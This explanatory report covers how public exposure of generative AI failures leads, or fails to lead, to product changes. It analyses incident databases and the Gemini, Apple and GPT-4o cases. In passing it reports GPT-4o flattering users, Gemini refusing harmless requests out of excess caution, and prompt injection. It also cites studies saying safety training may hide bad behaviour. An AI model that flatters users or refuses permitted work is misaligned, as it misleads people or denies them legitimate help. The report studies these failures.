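# What public exposure of generative AI failures has changed in deployed products

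## How failures become public and what a company can change

Generative AI products write text or make images, sound and video on request. They include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, image generators, and the summaries that search engines place above their results. General-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

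The developer of a generative AI product is the organisation that built the model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that offers it to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. An airline whose help desk runs on another company's model is only a deployer, so it has fewer ways to fix what goes wrong.

Usually, only the person who receives a bad answer sees it. Exposure is the moment a failure first reaches a wide public. From then on, outsiders can watch what the company does and measure how long it takes.

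### Routes to the public

Failures become public most quickly through users' screenshots. Someone posts a strange or dangerous answer, other people try the same request, and the press picks it up. Something similar happened in spring 2025, when an update caused ChatGPT's GPT-4o model to flatter its users. VentureBeat reported that criticism mounted rapidly, and OpenAI soon restored an earlier version. A screenshot alone is weak evidence because people can fake it and the same request may not produce the same answer twice.

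Press investigations take longer. Reporters try the product themselves, interview people it has harmed, and normally ask the company for comment before they publish. The company therefore often learns of the failure before the public does, and may have worked for a week on a fix that appears the day the article does. Researchers and consumer groups who publish tests sometimes give similar notice. If they also release their questions, anyone can repeat the test six months later, which is an advantage over the other routes.

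A lawsuit can reveal private conversations that no journalist has seen, often months after the harm. It can also force a company to hand over internal records, a process called legal discovery. Sean McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the prospect of discovery makes companies reluctant to write down what their products have done wrong. Leaks can expose what companies wrote down despite that reluctance. Leaked documents tend to reveal a rule or a known problem, while a screenshot shows only an output, and they can settle whether the company knew. If the scandal is about a written rule, the company's obvious first move is to rewrite the rule, whether or not the product then changes.

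### Why makers miss failures

Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to an instruction that somebody wrote. They can't do this with a language model's answer, because the model builds it piece by piece from probabilities learned from an enormous body of text. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) lists some of the consequences. A model can produce a statement that is fluent, specific and wrong. It can answer the same request differently on two occasions, and an update can change its behaviour. Text that it retrieves from elsewhere can also redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. A product that passes a test may therefore fail the same test later.

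Products can also fail when people use them in ways the developer did not foresee. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) calls this "unanticipated use" when the use is plausible, and treats the breakdown of a safety feature as a separate kind of failure. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that testing before release covers failures that somebody thought to test for, and that monitoring after release has gaps too. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents.

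"Unforeseen" only partly describes the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before release generally looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, according to passages that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted from OpenAI's account. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns.

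### What a company can alter after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists controls for a model that is already in use, from bans on individual users to complete shutdown. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks, but most of the same controls also apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The company must still control access to the model, because once it has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot enforce most of these restrictions on the copies.

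The fastest fix is to block a word or query. The company adds it to a list, and the product refuses or doesn't answer any request that contains it. This can take minutes, and it blocks the exact request that became public. Requests that use synonyms, misspellings or other languages still get through, and the block also affects people who use the word for harmless reasons.

Editing the system prompt is nearly as quick. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message, so a new sentence there can change the tone or put a subject off limits however the user phrases the request. The edit doesn't change the model itself, which follows such instructions most of the time but may stop following them if a user persists. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap against the flattery, and began restoring the previous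 model the next day.

Output filters take more work. A separate program checks each answer, and often each request, and blocks those that fall into a forbidden category. Sidhu and colleagues describe how large providers run several layers, with fast filters acting during the conversation and slower ones rechecking whatever the fast ones flagged. A filter can catch a whole class of answers, whereas a word list catches one phrasing. But the model can still produce the material, and the company has to decide how strict to make the filter. A strict filter blocks breast-cancer leaflets along with pornography, while a lax one lets some pornography through.

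Limits on use reduce the number of answers a model gives without changing their content. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on requests per hour, automatic resets after a certain number of messages, and limits on the outside tools a model can operate. These help when harm comes from volume, such as thousands of fake images, or from very long conversations, but they don't prevent a dangerous reply to a first question.

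A company can also restrict access by age, payment or country. Paying customers are easier to identify than people who reach a model through another firm's app, so a paywall discourages anonymous abuse. An age limit excludes the users the public worries about most, and a country block responds to a particular regulator. The product behaves as before for everyone who still has access, and some of the people excluded will get back in by giving a false birthday or routing their connection through another country.

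Reverting to an earlier model works only if an update introduced the failure and the old version is still available. It restores behaviour the company already knows, including the old version's faults, but loses the update's improvements.

Retraining changes the model's own tendencies and usually takes weeks or months. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human ratings steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, cite studies arguing that such training may merely hide bad behaviour. A retrained model can also fail in new ways, so the company has to test it again. OpenAI restored the old model first, and its *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* listed changes to training among the further steps.

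A company can shut a product down very quickly, but this is a last resort because it can lose the company business. O'Brien and colleagues report that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica in three days over fabrications. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more as models become part of other firms' products, because a shutdown breaks those products and sends customers to competitors. A shutdown stops the harm while the product is offline, but the cause will still be there if the company relaunches the same system.

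A deployer that rents its model can use most of the quick methods and can always switch its own service off. It usually cannot retrain the model, and it can revert only to versions that the developer still offers.

### The incident databases

Three public catalogues record much of what outsiders know about these failures. All of them rely mainly on news reports.

The AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation accident records, grew out of work that McGregor began in late 2018. Its editors gather reports about one event into a single record, which names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. The database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. This definition excludes much of what embarrasses companies.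 Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", not an incident. Editors applied the definition more loosely in older records. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, three of the twelve full matches for 2025 were safety tests.

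The AIAAIC Repository, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It is independent of government and industry, according to the description in the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, and it takes in controversies as well as incidents. A complete entry describes the event and what happened afterwards, with references to outside reporting. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) could therefore use 1,060 entries to study the aftermath of AI harm in *What Comes After Harm?*

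The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the largely automatic AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred) and unrelated news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the system adds articles to an event for only four days, and that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a company repairs its product after two weeks, the original record will probably not include the repair.

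All three databases rely on news, which skews them towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that a rising incident count can mean more reporting, more use of AI, or more harm per use. The databases also lack the technical evidence that would show whether a repair worked. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor do not hold activity logs or system details, while developers have full access to their own systems.

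The AI Incident Database has tried to get companies to fill that gap. In December 2022 it launched a form for companies to report on their own incidents, a practice that Schwartz (2022) borrowed from computer security in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*. Few have used the form. The database defines an official response as a public response from an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. A response typically covers what happened, why, and what the entity has done or will do to repair the damage and prevent a repeat, but Richards and colleagues report that in practice a direct acknowledgement of the incident was enough to count as one.

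The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor defines a response differently, as any concrete action that any party takes because of the event, including court orders and regulators' inquiries. A regulator's fine therefore counts as a response even if the company says nothing. The older definition is met when a company publishes a frank explanation, whether or not it changes anything. Neither definition separates changes to the product from other responses, and counts made under the two are not comparable.

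### Five outcomes and four dates

A narrower scale avoids that trouble by looking only at what the company did.

| Outcome | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No reply, and no visible change in the product |
| Statement only | An apology, denial, explanation or promise, while the product behaves as before |
| Patch | The product behaves differently but the feature stays |
| Policy change | New written rules, age limits or terms of use, which may or may not alter the product |
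| Withdrawal | The feature or product is off, for a time or for good |

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. Xiao and colleagues did not count isolated public statements as what they called substantial action, and Popchanovska and colleagues added "avoidance and denial" to an existing list of company measures after reading thousands of news articles. The order of the rows is only a rough guide to strength, since a good filter protects more people than a new paragraph in the terms of use. A case can also go through several outcomes. A new paywall or country block counts as a patch because the feature remains available to other users.

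"Nothing" here means that no one outside the company noticed a change. Companies change products without announcing it, and a product can change a great deal while keeping the same name.

The dates are those of exposure, the first statement, the first change, and any recurrence or reversal. Recurrence means that the same kind of failure appears again after the company said it had acted. Reversal means that the company undid its own change. A change counts as lasting if, months later, it is still in force and still works when somebody tests it. A single "end date" would be too ambiguous to use instead. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template includes one without defining it, so it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The date on an AI Incident Database record can't replace the date of exposure either, because the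 database's editors prefer the day of the harmful event, which may be months before any publicity.

In an invented case, a supermarket chain offers a recipe chatbot that runs on another company's model. The exposure comes on 3 March, when a customer posts a screenshot in which the chatbot recommends keeping home-made garlic oil in a cupboard for a month, which can cause botulism. On 4 March a spokesperson says that the chain takes food safety seriously, and the case's status is then "statement only". The first change comes on 6 March, three days after exposure, when a patch stops the chatbot from answering any request that contains the words "garlic oil". On 20 March the chain makes a policy change that doesn't alter the chatbot, adding a line to its terms of use telling customers to check all recipes themselves.

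On 2 May, 57 days after the patch, a reporter asks the chatbot about garlic confit, which is garlic cooked and stored in oil, and gets the old advice. The chain switches the chatbot off on 9 May, 67 days after exposure, so the outcome changes from repair to withdrawal. Anyone who stopped tracking the case at the end of March would have recorded a repair in three days.

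## How often exposure is followed by change, according to incident databases

Published figures for how often action follows public exposure of an AI failure range from about 4% to 71%, mostly because researchers counted different things. The lowest figure covers only permanent shutdowns, while the highest includes any corrective step by anyone, including a judge. In the count that best fits the outcome scale, which runs from no change to withdrawal, companies removed, redesigned or shut down something after 10% to 23% of incidents.

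### Statements and changes

That count comes from Xiao and colleagues, who used all 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC Repository had received before December 2024. Three researchers read the entries, noted who had done what after the harm, and drew up a list of ten kinds of action. Xiao and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to mark which of these actions had been taken in each incident and by whom, based on the incident's summary and linked articles. One incident can have several marks.

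| Action after the incident | By anyone | By AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 (51.0%) | 489 (46.1%) |
| Removal of content, or product recall | 121 (11.4%) | 97 (9.2%) |
| Change to design or development | 112 (10.6%) | 109 (10.3%) |
| Change to law or policy | 79 (7.5%) | 29 (2.7%) |
| Compensation | 65 (6.1%) | 53 (5.0%) |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 (4.4%) | 39 (3.7%) |

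Companies issued statements more than four times as often as they took any other action in the table. Because the rows overlap, the number of incidents followed by at least one of the three product measures (removal, redesign, discontinuation) can only be given as a range. It is 245 incidents (23%) if no company took more than one of these measures in the same incident, and 109 (10%) if the measures overlapped completely.

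The categories fit the outcome scale only roughly. "Removal" covers recalls, but also taking down particular outputs or training data while the system keeps running, which is closer to a patch than to a withdrawal. "Discontinuation" means a permanent or long-term shutdown, so a feature that a company switches off for three weeks doesn't clearly fit either category. Xiao and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether discontinued features stayed retired, and that similar functions sometimes came back in modified form. The row for law and policy consists mostly of government actions, but it includes some company changes. For example, TikTok added a Dutch version of its privacy policy in a case where the Dutch data protection authority also fined the company €750,000.

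To test the model's coding, the researchers coded 200 cases by hand, 20 for each kind of action. The model's coding matched theirs in 87% of cases on whether an action had happened (90% for removals, 85% each for statements and discontinuations, and 80% for design changes) and in 79% on who had taken it. Human coders agreed with one another 93% of the time, so some of the disagreement probably reflects vague news stories.

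These scores don't give a margin of error for the rare outcomes. Each set of 20 had ten positive and ten negative examples, but the model found a discontinuation in only 47 of the 1,060 incidents. It made three errors in the discontinuation set. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether these were false alarms or missed cases, but their scores for naming the actor, which cover only the cases that human coders marked as positive, imply that all three were false alarms. If three in ten of the 47 are also wrong, the real number is about 33, or 3% of incidents.

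The model missed no shutdowns in the ten negative examples, but ten is a very small sample. If 5% of the incidents it marked as having no shutdown did end in one, that would add about 50 cases and raise the rate to 8%, yet a check of ten examples would still find no misses about 60% of the time. The same check for design changes found three false alarms and one miss. If the model missed one in ten of the 948 incidents with no recorded design change, about 95 changes went uncounted, nearly as many as the 112 it found. The published rate for design changes could therefore be several points too low.

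The AI Incident Database gives a much smaller figure for company responses. Its editors began tagging responses at the start of 2023, and Richards and colleagues found tags in 48 of 962 incidents, or 5%. The tags covered 163 reports, with 28 in one incident and one each in 25 others. Only five of the reports met the database's older definition of an official response. The paper gives this as five out of 64 in one passage and five out of 163 in another, but only 163 fits its statement that 97% of the tagged reports fail the definition.

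Richards and colleagues describe the official responses to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, to a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and to the images of people made by Google's Gemini. According to them, the organisations said they intended to learn from what had happened but did not say what they would do differently.

The 5% figure probably understates how often companies react, and it doesn't measure how often they change a product. Xiao and colleagues found public statements in half of the AIAAIC cases, many of them presumably quotations from a spokesperson in a news story. The news stories in the AI Incident Database must contain many such quotations too, so its editors probably left most of them untagged. If a company repairs its product without comment, the incident also gets no tag.

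### Whose action counts

The 71% at the top of the range comes from Popchanovska and colleagues, who pooled 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor. They had the model GPT-5-mini list every mitigation that an article explicitly mentioned, and it found at least one in about 71% of the articles. (The paper gives the number as 6,902 in one place and 6,893 in another, which makes no difference to the percentage.)

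The paper defines mitigation very broadly, including lawsuits, court orders, regulators' fines and even a company's denial of responsibility. In its worked example, the model extracted nine mitigations from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children. These included the removal of more than 50 channels, YouTube's apology, and its statement that it acts quickly when it discovers inappropriate content. The apology and the claim about acting quickly are both statements on the outcome scale, and an article that contained only those two would still have counted towards the 71%.

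Counting articles also gives the most weight to the biggest scandals. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database, so a single incident can count dozens of times. If heavily covered incidents are also the ones in which somebody acts, which seems likely, the rate per article will be higher than the rate per incident. Popchanovska and colleagues reviewed 300 classified texts by hand but published no accuracy figure. They report that the share of each category changed by only 1 to 3% when they reworded their instructions to the model. This suggests the results are consistent, but a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

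Xiao and colleagues got a fairly similar result when they read their entries by hand. They found tangible outcomes in 671 of the 1,060 incidents, or 63%, counting refunds, redesigns, staffing changes and investigations with consequences, whoever brought them about. Companies took product measures in at most 23% of incidents, so in roughly 40% something tangible happened but the company did not visibly remove, redesign or shut down anything. Regulators were often the ones who acted. They and other government bodies took part in 220 of the 357 investigations and in 101 of the 114 cases that ended in penalties.

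Who acted also complicates the best-known finding of Richards and colleagues, that a known responsible party does not make a response more likely. One organisation was both developer and deployer in about 45% of all incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with tagged responses.

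But no company can respond when nobody knows who built or ran the system. About 80% of those cases involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from victims, parents, schools and legislators. One case, about fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, had 21 responses. So the comparison shows where public demands for action were strongest, but it is poor evidence of how identifiable companies behave. The numbers are also small. The 33% corresponds to 16 incidents, compared with about 22 for a proportional share, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

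Richards and colleagues discuss seven incidents with responses in which the company was both developer and deployer and the victims were its own users. In three, public authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trade or data law. They call the responses in the other four mostly insubstantial. They include a company's decision to disable features temporarily among these, though it would be a withdrawal on the outcome scale. They also contrast two incidents involving Microsoft. The company published a blog post after Tay abused members of the public, but it opened an official investigation within a month after an incident that harmed an organisation. They suspect that organisations have more leverage than individual users, but they call the evidence tentative.

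### Withdrawal at 4.4% and at 57.5%

The studies disagree most about how often systems are withdrawn. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, while Xiao and colleagues report 4.4% for discontinuation.

Part of the gap comes from how discontinuation is defined. Xiao and colleagues counted only permanent or long-term shutdowns as discontinuation and put recalls and removals in a separate category. Combining the two categories gives between 11.4% and 15.8%, depending on how many incidents appear in both.

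The 57.5% withdrawal rate reported by Mumtaz and colleagues depends partly on how they selected incidents. They began with 1,365 records and kept the 1,123 that dated from 2020 to 2026 and were relevant to the governance of systems already in use. They then excluded deliberate misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568, and finally scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases of limited relevance. Many of the excluded incidents, such as anonymous calls using a cloned voice, involved nothing that could be withdrawn. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of whether organisations meet their obligations, but it raises the withdrawal rate. The 57.5% corresponds to 276 incidents, which would be 20% of the original 1,365 if none of the excluded records involved a withdrawal.

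| What the rate covers | Rate |
|---|---|
| Permanent or long-term shutdowns in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents | 4.4% |
| The same, plus removals of content and recalls | 11.4% to 15.8% |
| Recall, suspension or removal in all 1,365 AI Incident Database records, if the excluded ones had none | 20.2% |
| Recall, suspension or removal in the 480 selected records | 57.5% |

The third row is a minimum, because some of the 885 excluded incidents surely led to a withdrawal. If they did so at the 15.8% rate, the figure for the whole database would be about 30%. Differences between the databases and errors in coding the incidents would then account for the remaining gap of about 15 percentage points.

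The coding is questionable because Mumtaz and colleagues used software that searched the reports for words related to recall, suspension and shutdown. A match shows only that a report contains such a word. An article about a faulty cheating detector might mention a suspended pupil, and one about a car crash might mention the recall of an older model. An incident with thirty long articles has many chances to produce a match.

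Mumtaz and colleagues' own results point to the same problem. They searched separately for words about remediation and correction, as signs that an organisation had responded to the risk, and found none in 92.7% of incidents. It is hard to see how organisations could have withdrawn systems in 57.5% of cases while responding in only 7.3%. The researchers did not compare the software's coding with experts' judgements, which they recommend for future research, so the 57.5% has no known error rate. The AIAAIC figures of roughly 4% to 16% are a better guide to withdrawal as the outcome scale defines it, temporary or permanent, although, as noted above, few of those cases were checked.

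### What news coverage does to the rate

All four studies depend on what the press covered and what somebody then put into a database, a deeper problem that better coding would not solve. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record, and get that record to a person who reports it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. Because losses compound at each stage, only 12% of cases would reach the database if 70% passed each filter.

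Some failures are more likely than others to get into an incident database, so the recorded cases are not a fair sample. Mengesha and colleagues consider a case very likely to get in if, for example, an American chatbot produces something shocking, the story goes viral and the company makes a public statement. The company's reaction helps make the story newsworthy, so it affects both the outcome and the chance that the incident is recorded.

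A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the rate. Suppose 1,000 failures become public in a year and companies change the product after 300 of them, a true rate of 30%. Suppose also that announcing a change brings a second round of coverage, so the database captures 20% of the failures that led to a change and 5% of the others. It then holds 60 cases with a change and 35 without. A researcher who codes these records perfectly will find that 63% of exposures led to a change.

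The same 1,000 failures can also produce a rate that is much too low. Suppose instead that the database captures 10% of every kind of failure, so it holds 100 cases, 30 of which led to a change. In ten of those 30, the company changed the product without telling anyone, and in another ten it made the change two months later, after press coverage had ended. The records then show a change in only ten cases, a rate of 10% rather than 30%.

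Both kinds of distortion occur in the real databases. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues count 123 named contributors behind 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific submitter stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. A repair made months later may never be recorded, especially in the OECD monitor, with its four-day limit. Companies' own disclosures rarely supply this missing information. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of securities filings, only 1% of 1,901 incidents led to a revision that named the technology, product, feature or harm involved.

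Mumtaz and colleagues report that outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 95% of their 480 incidents, while internal monitoring detected only 24. Reliance on news also explains much of this difference. As they acknowledge, a failure that a company finds and fixes before anyone notices has little chance of entering a database of news reports. The 95% therefore doesn't measure the share of all failures that outsiders find.

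*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), discussed earlier, draws on Microsoft's internal records. Most of the incidents were slow performance or failed deployments, which are not the kind of failure that makes headlines, but the study shows how much repair work the public never sees. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the incidents, yet only 7.6% of the fixes changed code. Engineers short of time favoured quick measures such as rolling back to an earlier version, which can look from outside as though nothing happened.

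Mumtaz and colleagues also argue that internal monitoring is closely tied to better conduct. Their benchmark is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. By their coding, 87.5% of internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with this duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But their measure of compliance combines monitoring keywords with how the incident came to light, so internal detection itself raises the score it is supposed to predict. They warn that the internal group is small and may consist of better-run organisations, but this circularity seems to me the larger problem.

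### Generative products within the samples

All four samples mix generative products with other kinds of AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), an earlier count of the AI Incident Database, lists Tesla as the most frequent deployer, with 39 incidents, while OpenAI had 20. One of the removals Xiao and colleagues counted was Tesla's recall of about 50,000 vehicles to remove an "Assertive" driving mode after regulators raised safety concerns. Chatbot makers seldom face a regulator with that kind of power, so recall rates from a mixed sample may not apply to them.

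Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) compiled a sample suited to a generative-only count in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They selected by hand 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository in which a generative system was at fault. They coded the harm, its cause and its victims, but not what the company did next. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also coded harms and causes but not responses, in 1,331 incidents involving children. Its sample includes non-generative systems, such as a school's weapons detector.

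Most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied arose from how people used the system, and most harmed someone other than the user. Deliberate misuse was common. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse, so their 57.5% leaves out much of what goes wrong with generative products.

Richards and colleagues report no responses for one generative subgroup, large language models that businesses or individuals deployed but had not developed. Their appendix, however, lists different organisations as the deployer and developer of Bing Chat and includes one response for it, described as a blog post about changes to the chatbot's safeguards.

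## Features withdrawn within days or weeks: Gemini's pictures of people, Apple's news summaries, Instagram's photo tool

Some of the best-known withdrawals were temporary, which the incident counts capture poorly. Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024 and announced the feature's return in August. Apple switched off AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025 and restored them that September. In July 2026 Meta took three days to remove a tool that put other people's Instagram photos into AI images, and did not promise to bring it back.

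Outsiders can judge a repair only once the feature is back and somebody has tested it.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users began sharing historically inaccurate pictures it had made. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Tom's Hardware reproduced a 21 February post showing Gemini's pictures of America's Founding Fathers and the pope. Other users complained that Gemini refused to draw white people or drew people of other races instead. Dexerto's *Google brings back controversial AI image generation tool after backlash* reports that one user asked for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got an Indian woman with dyed hair.

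Google first responded with a statement acknowledging inaccuracies in some historical images and saying it was working to improve them "immediately". Futurism's *Has Google really done its homework?* later criticized the company over that promise. On Thursday 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. By then, critics including Elon Musk were calling Google "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, and some suspected a deliberate bias against white people.

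A day later, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The first was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that requests for football players or someone walking a dog would not always produce the same ethnicity, but had made no exception for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as a particular group at a particular time in history. The second was that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it misclassified them as sensitive.

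This account would explain both sets of complaints, since too much variety would produce the soldiers and too much caution would produce the refusals. Google therefore had two problems to fix, and fixing one might not fix the other. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, but he didn't say what the tuning consisted of, so readers of his post couldn't tell how much work the repairs would take.

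Google spoke of bringing back Gemini's pictures of people within a few weeks, according to Tom's Hardware, but it took 188 days. On 28 August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that they would return over the following days, using a new model, Imagen 3, instead of Imagen 2. At first, only paying subscribers would get them, and only in English. Gemini would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of minors, or scenes with excessive gore, violence or sex. Dexerto adds that Google applied the rule on identifiable people to some requests that might lead to a picture of someone prominent.

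Most of these limits have little to do with the February complaints, which were about inaccurate images of soldiers. Some weren't new, since Raghavan had written that Google tuned the original feature to avoid violent and sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. One sentence of the August announcement lists the measures that do relate to the February faults: technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. Google gave no results for any of them in the announcement.

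*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on the new model, includes experiments on safety and responsibility risks. These are useful, but Raghavan had traced the trouble to how Google tuned the feature inside Gemini, which he described as separate from the company's underlying models. Good results for the model alone would not show that the app had stopped producing historically inaccurate pictures of German soldiers.

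There is little outside evidence on how well the fix worked, and nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test using the February requests. No second wave of screenshots followed, which suggests that Google fixed the worst problems, although fewer people could make such pictures in the first months because the feature was restricted to subscribers. Raghavan had not ruled out further embarrassing or offensive results. He had promised only that Google would keep acting on problems it identified.

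### Apple's news summaries

Apple's summaries failed in a different way, by sometimes misstating facts. They are part of Apple Intelligence, the company's suite of AI tools, and condense several alerts from one app into a single notification on the phone's lock screen. Apple released them in October 2024. Fowler (2025), a technology columnist at The Washington Post, had noted the errors while reviewing a test version that summer, and did so again at the release. One summary he received contained the false claim that Donald Trump had endorsed Tim Walz for president.

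On 21 November an iPhone summarised a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested", and a ProPublica journalist posted the screenshot. Apple launched its news summaries in Britain on 11 December, and within 48 hours they produced the error that forced Apple to act. It was a false headline under the BBC's name, saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and reported the complaint on 13 December. Apple declined to comment.

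The alert was more convincing than most chatbot errors because it appeared beside the BBC's name and its other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC's real notification had described Mangione as the suspect in a shooting who had made an angry outburst outside court. Apple's model seems to have linked the shooting to the wrong person. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points to a problem that better wording can't fix, which is that the model has to shorten an already very short notification without seeing the article behind it.

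That same month, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called on Apple to remove the feature, as Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature* reported. Apple left the feature running, and on 3 January 2025 it produced two more false alerts from BBC stories. One named Luke Littler as world darts champion before he had played the final. The other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, an error that MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) traces to a story about a Brazilian player.

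Apple first responded formally on 6 January, 24 days after the BBC made its complaint public. It said a software update "in the coming weeks" would label text written by Apple Intelligence more clearly. It also said the summaries were optional and still in beta, a public test version, and encouraged users to report anything odd.

Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, told the BBC that Apple's news summaries were "clearly not ready", and the National Union of Journalists wanted Apple to remove them. RSF's Vincent Berthier said the label "just transfers the responsibility to users", according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. His criticism was fair, because readers can check a summary only by opening the story, which the summary is meant to save them from doing.

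On 15 January Fowler posted a summary of Washington Post alerts and wrote that Apple had got every fact wrong. According to the summary, Pete Hegseth, then the nominee for defence secretary, had lost his job and two other nominees had been confirmed. In a post quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Fowler called it "wildly irresponsible" to leave the summaries on for news apps. The next day Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

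Apple suspended the news summaries 34 days after the BBC reported its complaint and 56 days after the Netanyahu screenshot. The change at first reached only a beta release for developers, as CNN explained, and everyone else had to wait for the finished update, iOS 18.3, later in January. Ordinary iPhone users could therefore have read that Apple had suspended the summaries while still receiving them. Apple kept the feature for other kinds of app and carried out its labelling plan, with italic type, a clearer notice about errors, and a way to turn summaries off from the lock screen.

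In the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, RSF said that the news summaries should not return until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out in the same article that without human oversight, companies have no systematic way to guarantee that a model will never make things up. Under RSF's condition, then, summaries without that oversight could never return. Apple evidently had a less strict standard in mind, since it called the suspension temporary from the start.

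Apple restored the summaries in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). They reached the public in September. Users now choose which kinds of app to summarise, and only the news and entertainment option carries a warning. AppleInsider quotes the red text: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary also has a line naming Apple Intelligence as its source. RSF had rejected much the same remedy in January, though this version is harder to miss and gives users a choice at the outset.

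It is harder to tell whether the summaries are also more accurate. Apple said little about what it had changed in the model. Testers still found muddled results during the summer trial, including one reproduced by heise online that ran together cannabis, Ozzy Osbourne and "smell and age intelligence". The BBC asked Apple not to reactivate the feature. But a month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of new scandals. Its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all his apps, and could not recall any since the feature returned. This is one person's memory, and he wasn't looking only at news, but it suggests an improvement.

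AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, systematically tested Apple's model for bias and published the results in February 2026 as *On-Device Foundational Biases*. The study did not measure how often the model gets real headlines wrong. The group gave the model 200 invented news stories and found that its summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. The group also tested the model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios. In 15% of them, the model made an association that the text did not contain, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size.

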